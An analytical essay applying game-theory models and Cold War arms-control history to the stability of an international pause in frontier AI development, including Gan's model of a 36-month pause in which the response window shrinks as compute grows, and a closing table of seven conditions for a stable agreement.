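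A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 points every year. A state that cheats gets 5 a year until its rival responds, and 1 a year after that. If the response takes *d* years, those years carry a share 1 − *δ*ᵈ of the total weight of the future, and all later years carry the remaining *δ*ᵈ. On average, cheating therefore yields

5(1 − *δ*ᵈ) + 1 × *δ*ᵈ = 5 − 4*δ*ᵈ

points a year. Restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*ᵈ, which means *δ*ᵈ ≥ 1/2.

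| Years before the rival responds | Lowest discount factor at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

Quick detection can therefore keep cooperation stable even when leaders care little about the future. But *d* runs until the response takes effect, which can be long after the cheating is discovered. If a satellite spots a banned factory within a month and the other side needs four years to reopen its own, the cheater still has the advantage for about four years.

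The threshold of 1/2 depends on the payoffs. If cheating yielded 21 points a year instead of 5, the threshold would be 18/20, or 0.9. A state with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep the original agreement if it expected a response to cheating within six and a half years. With the higher payoff for cheating, it would keep the agreement only if it expected a response within one year.

*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) describes two earlier results on how delay affects cooperation. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that players can keep cooperating even when they see each other's moves late, provided they wait long enough before responding. Other researchers let players switch strategies at any moment and found that cooperation increased as reactions became faster.

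Even when restraint is stable, so is mutual arming. If each state expects the other to arm every year, its best reply is to arm too, however patient it is. The calculation also assumes that the victim can still punish the cheater after *d* years. The threat of punishment won't deter a state that can gain a decisive lead before its rival reacts, perhaps through a secret AI project.

### Gan's model of an AI pause

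In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers two countries that agree in the same month to stop improving their frontier AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. One country leads the other by six months, and each can secretly resume development. If one does, the other must act by a deadline.

Gan calculates the payoffs from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 point to each country, and control over the resulting AI is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless only one advances. Advancing subtracts 0.8 points and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do.

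| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the countries need inspectors. If inspectors discover a breakout within the response window, the other country resumes development and each gets 1.0 points, as in a race. The threat to resume is credible because that country would get only 0.6 points by waiting.

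Let *q* be the chance that a breakout goes undiscovered until it is too late. Cheating yields 3.2*q* + 1.0(1 − *q*) on average, which is no better than 2.5 if *q* is at most 68 per cent. Inspectors therefore need only a 32 per cent chance of discovering a breakout in time.

The response window is initially 12 months, although the follower is only six months behind. Gan assumes that 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it and must close the last part of the gap through its own, slower research. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires inspections thorough enough to find a secret project at an average rate of about once every 31 months (0.0319 times a month).

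Each country loses 27 points for every unit of this monthly rate, so it loses 0.86 points to deterrence. It would accept a loss of at most 1.5 points, the difference between the 2.5 points it gets from a pause and the 1.0 it gets from a race. A loss of 1.5 points allows 0.0556 findings a month, which is enough to deter a breakout only if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

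In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months even during the pause. Neither country's models improve, so the gap between them stays the same. But a secret project that starts later has more chips and closes the gap faster.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Cost to each country (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 |
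| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 |

At month 18.9, the window reaches 6.89 months and the cost of deterrence reaches 1.5 points. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for inspections. Gan suggests using the model to test proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause for five years.

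| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Resuming development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

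Halving the cost of monitoring protects the agreement for almost the whole pause. A breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the pause is due to end. Shared safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe during a pause from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 points. Cheating then becomes less tempting, and both countries are willing to spend more on inspections.

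In Gan's model, the countries cannot limit compute itself. Such a limit would stop the window from shrinking, but it would be expensive because ordinary customers also use the same chips.

According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. That is close to Gan's six, but the lag does not show how long the response window is. A follower that relies on the leader's ideas needs 12 months to catch up, while one that does its own research with equal compute needs 4.4. Restricting China's access to chips could therefore make an agreement easier to keep, though Chinese officials regard those restrictions as hostile.

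### What the date depends on

Gan's preprint uses an invented example. He writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he also chose the cost of monitoring, so 18.9 months is not a reliable estimate of how long a real agreement would last. The direction of the result is better supported, because the response window shrinks as compute grows in every variant he tries that starts with one.

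Gan counts only resources in the cost of monitoring and leaves out the risk that inspectors will learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. If inspections gave away secrets worth as much as the inspections cost, the effective cost of monitoring would double and the agreement would never start.

A government might also find a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery alarmingly low. That chance is enough to deter a rival whose payoffs match the model, but one that cheats anyway succeeds about two times in three. A 90 per cent chance of discovery within 12 months would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

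In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the paused leader but still loses the race, because the leader resumes on schedule and has more compute. This contradicts his assumption that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. A breakout is therefore worth attempting only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example to hack into the other country's networks.

If a race is dangerous enough, the leader's threat to resume development is not credible. The scenario from which Gan takes many of his figures implies an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, twice the figure in his game. At that level the leader would rather let its rival win than resume development, so no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and at the usual monitoring cost the agreement then lasts until month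 10.4.

### How much the first cheater gains

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study of tamper-resistant AI chips, reduce stability to a single inequality. An agreement that preserves the balance of power is worth 1. Winning an AI race is worth *U*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If *c* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the chance that the first state to cheat wins, the agreement is stable when

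*U*(1 − *c*)*p* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, cheating benefits only a state with more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. Between equal rivals, prompt discovery of cheating would keep that chance near 50 per cent. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent, and a small head start could be enough to break the agreement.

According to the inequality, if winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is above one in three, cheating is not worthwhile even for a state certain to win the race. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at two in three, apparently by mistake. Unlike Gan, they assume that the victim always races once it discovers cheating, so greater danger can only make the agreement in their model more stable.

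Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes cheating look less attractive than it is. If a state that lost the race still kept 0.3 points, the first threshold would fall from 74 to 68 per cent.

The inequality also applies to the decision to join an agreement. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 points from a race, so it would not join an equal agreement worth 1 point. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions, and a fairly small one would be enough in this case.

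The advantage of cheating first depends partly on how the agreement works. If it relies only on inspectors, the other state can resume work the day it learns of a violation. But if the chips themselves enforce the rules and one state finds a way around them, its rival's chips remain restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on inspection to be more stable. However, these agreements leave both sides with large amounts of unrestricted compute, so if one collapses, the race that follows could be very fast.

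### Third states

The models have two players, but many agreements have to remain stable when there is a third. Gan calculates that a leader that pauses alone has 12 months before a follower six months behind overtakes it. If the United States and China paused together while another country six months behind them carried on, they would have about the same amount of time before it overtook them.

Few countries have enough chips for this today. Even so, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats non-member states as one of two main threats to the agreement, along with secret projects inside member states. Under the proposal, members would keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment from non-members and put pressure on them through diplomacy and sanctions.

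Nuclear weapons pose a harder three-sided problem. If the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States and China combined, both can be satisfied only if China has none. *Roundtable 13-9* (Wirtz, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022), a discussion of a book on arms control, notes that even two countries struggled to agree on the balance during the Cold War. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) advises negotiating with one rival when its forces are the main concern, and with many states when the threat could come from anywhere.

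Members of an arms treaty can also plan for a build-up by a country outside it. In the London naval treaty of 1936, Britain, France and the United States limited battleships to 35,000 tons but allowed themselves to build larger ones if a non-member did. In 1938, suspecting that Japan was building such ships, they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The clause let them respond without abandoning the treaty, but it had no effect on Japan.

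### Private companies

Gan does not model companies and governments together. A government can sign an agreement in good faith and still fail to control the companies that develop AI. It can also use those companies as an excuse for breaking the agreement itself. Aarne and Petrie describe how a government could let some chips "go missing" and claim that thieves or smugglers took them. They suggest chips that need a regularly renewed licence, so that the government could prove its honesty by letting the missing chips' licences expire, which would stop them working.

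Companies can also decide whether a treaty is politically possible. American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members, while American drug companies opposed the proposed inspections of biological facilities. AI companies might accept limits that also bind their foreign competitors, but like the drug companies, they have trade secrets to protect.

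A government that restrains its companies without an agreement with its rival may increase the risk of catastrophe. In one of Gan's simulations, a monthly ceiling on risk reduces the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent when there is no foreign rival. When a rival is racing, the same ceiling raises the worldwide chance of a catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader at the most dangerous stage and lets the rival catch up.

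### Responding to a violation

Grim trigger, which punishes any violation permanently, deters cheating well, but inspectors make mistakes. If they wrongly report a violation in 5 per cent of years, an agreement based on grim trigger has only a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

A milder response works almost as well. Suppose a state that cheats for one year faces two years of mutual arming, after which both states return to restraint. With the payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, the cheater gains 2 points once and loses 2 in each of the next two years. It does not benefit from cheating if *δ* + *δ*² ≥ 1, which requires a discount factor of at least about 0.62 instead of 0.50. The milder response therefore requires more patience, but it allows the agreement to survive a false alarm.

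Governments have often been even more forgiving. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Many Americans wanted to respond by leaving the treaty, but as Egel and Vaynman point out, the United States stayed in and negotiated the INF Treaty while the dispute continued. The two governments settled the dispute in 1989, after six years. The United States could safely wait that long because one radar could not protect the Soviet Union from thousands of warheads. If a government had only a few months to respond to a violation, the same wait would be disastrous.

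Negotiators can also write the response to a violation into the agreement. Under the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, any of the major powers could bring back United Nations sanctions if Iran broke its commitments. The deal contained no comparable penalty for the other side, and the United States left in 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later, and Britain, France and Germany used this power in 2025. The threat of sanctions may have restrained Iran at first, but it could not preserve the agreement once the United States had withdrawn the benefits.

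### Political upheaval

Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval in one country makes an agreement between rivals more likely. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests make outsiders less sure how that country will behave. It is enough for them to think that the country might have changed, even if they don't believe it has changed for the better.

An example with invented numbers shows how uncertainty could have this effect. A state gains 3 points from an agreement if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 5 points without monitoring, 2.5 with simple exchanges of information and 0.5 with intrusive inspections. The state also gives up 0.2 points to exchange information or 0.7 for inspections.

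| Chance that the rival will comply | No monitoring | Exchanging information | Intrusive inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 | Informal restraint |
| 80% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | Agreement with light monitoring |
| 40% | −1.8 | −0.5 | 0.2 | Agreement with inspections |
| 10% | −4.2 | −2.2 | −0.9 | No agreement |

When a state that trusted its rival becomes less certain, it moves from the first row to the second. Vaynman calls this hedging. When a state that expected cheating begins to see some chance of compliance, it moves from the last row to the third. She calls this risking. Doubt leads to a formal agreement in both cases, but the kind of monitoring depends on what the state believed before.

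Vaynman identifies and analyses about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, and examines cases such as the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers argued over how much verification the treaty needed and whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in the 1986 elections meant for Reagan. The treaty that followed had intrusive inspections, as Vaynman's theory of risking predicts.

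The American side of this account is more convincing than the Soviet side. Vaynman acknowledges that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce, and infers that Soviet leaders must have wondered whether the United States had become serious about restraint. The effects of uncertainty about a new leader are also hard to separate from the effects of the leader's actions, as with Gorbachev, who changed Soviet policy as well as making outsiders less certain about it.

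Upheaval can end agreements as well as start them. Donald Trump's election in 2016 led to American withdrawal from the Iran deal, the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty. A rival that has seen this may demand more of its benefits early, or refuse to give up anything it could not quickly rebuild. CISSM's *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes how many American supporters of binding treaties turned to voluntary measures in the 1990s, partly to avoid long fights over ratification. But a new government can drop voluntary measures more easily than treaties.

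### Gray's paradox

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control has never worked and never can. Wirtz and colleagues quote him as saying that it "works best when least needed". He reasoned that the more two countries want to fight, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. When they no longer want to fight, they can agree easily, but by then the agreement hardly matters.

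Dodge (2026) similarly argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that today's hostile governments limit only what they do not need, ignore treaties that become inconvenient and use negotiations to hold back American weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), the think tank that published her study, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order.

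Japan's conduct in the 1930s supports Gray, since it abandoned the naval limits when they hindered its expansion. So does the Moscow Treaty of 2002, in which the United States and Russia promised further nuclear cuts when relations were good and added no inspections. Dodge's example of the Soviet build-up after 1972 is weaker, because the agreements of that year limited missile launchers but not warheads, and the United States was already adding warheads to its own missiles.

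Rivals have also reached agreements in tense periods. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Egel and Vaynman cite the INF Treaty as another example. A follower of Gray could answer that the Soviet Union walked out of those talks in 1983, when relations were at their worst, and that the treaty was signed only after Gorbachev took power. Even the agreements of 1972, which Egel and Vaynman attribute to a period of détente, were signed less than three weeks after the United States mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

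An agreement made in calmer times can also prove useful when relations worsen. In 1988 India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992, even after their war in 1999. This record does not fit the claim that arms control comes too late to matter, though neither country has given up any weapons under the agreement.

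If every agreement counts as proof that relations were already good, no evidence could refute Gray's argument. It is strongest when one side wants war, because that side gains nothing from restraint. Two armed, fearful states that would rather not fight need limits badly, and both can gain from them. In 1963, for example, the American and Soviet governments distrusted each other deeply, but both had just been frightened by how close they had come to nuclear war.

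Some supporters of arms control think the United States must threaten a race to get an agreement. In the book that Wirtz and colleagues discuss, the former Pentagon official David Cooper credits Reagan's military build-up with making the Soviet Union accept deep cuts and inspections. Nancy Gallagher replies that another build-up would probably make Russia and China less interested in cooperation that stabilises deterrence. In Gan's terms, Cooper wants to make a race look worse to the rival. But if the rival concludes that the United States is seeking a decisive lead, it has more reason to break out first.

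### Seven conditions

The models and the historical cases suggest seven conditions for a stable agreement. The table applies them to New START (before the pandemic stopped its inspections), the Biological Weapons Convention and a pause in frontier AI.

| Condition | New START, 2011–2020 | Biological Weapons Convention | Pause in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side prefers mutual restraint to a race | Yes | Usually, because disease is a poor means of conquest | Only if leaders fear the race enough |
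| The victim can respond in time, and would | Yes; both sides had spare warheads | Doubtful, since cheating can stay hidden for decades | Perhaps at first, but less so as compute grows |
| The first cheater gains little | Yes; submarines could still retaliate | Uncertain | Unknown |
| Inspections cost less, in money and secrets, than the agreement is worth | Yes | The United States decided in 2001 that they did not | Unproven |
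| Outsiders cannot upset it | Less true as China's arsenal grew | Mostly; nearly every state has joined | True while few countries have enough chips |
| Governments control whoever could cheat | Yes; armed forces hold the weapons | Partly; many laboratories are private | Partly; companies build the models |
| It can survive new leaders and unrelated disputes | No | Yes, though members have cheated | Untested |

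New START met most of these conditions and still broke down. Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Neither Gan nor Aarne and Petrie allow for a state that gives up inspections because of an unrelated dispute.
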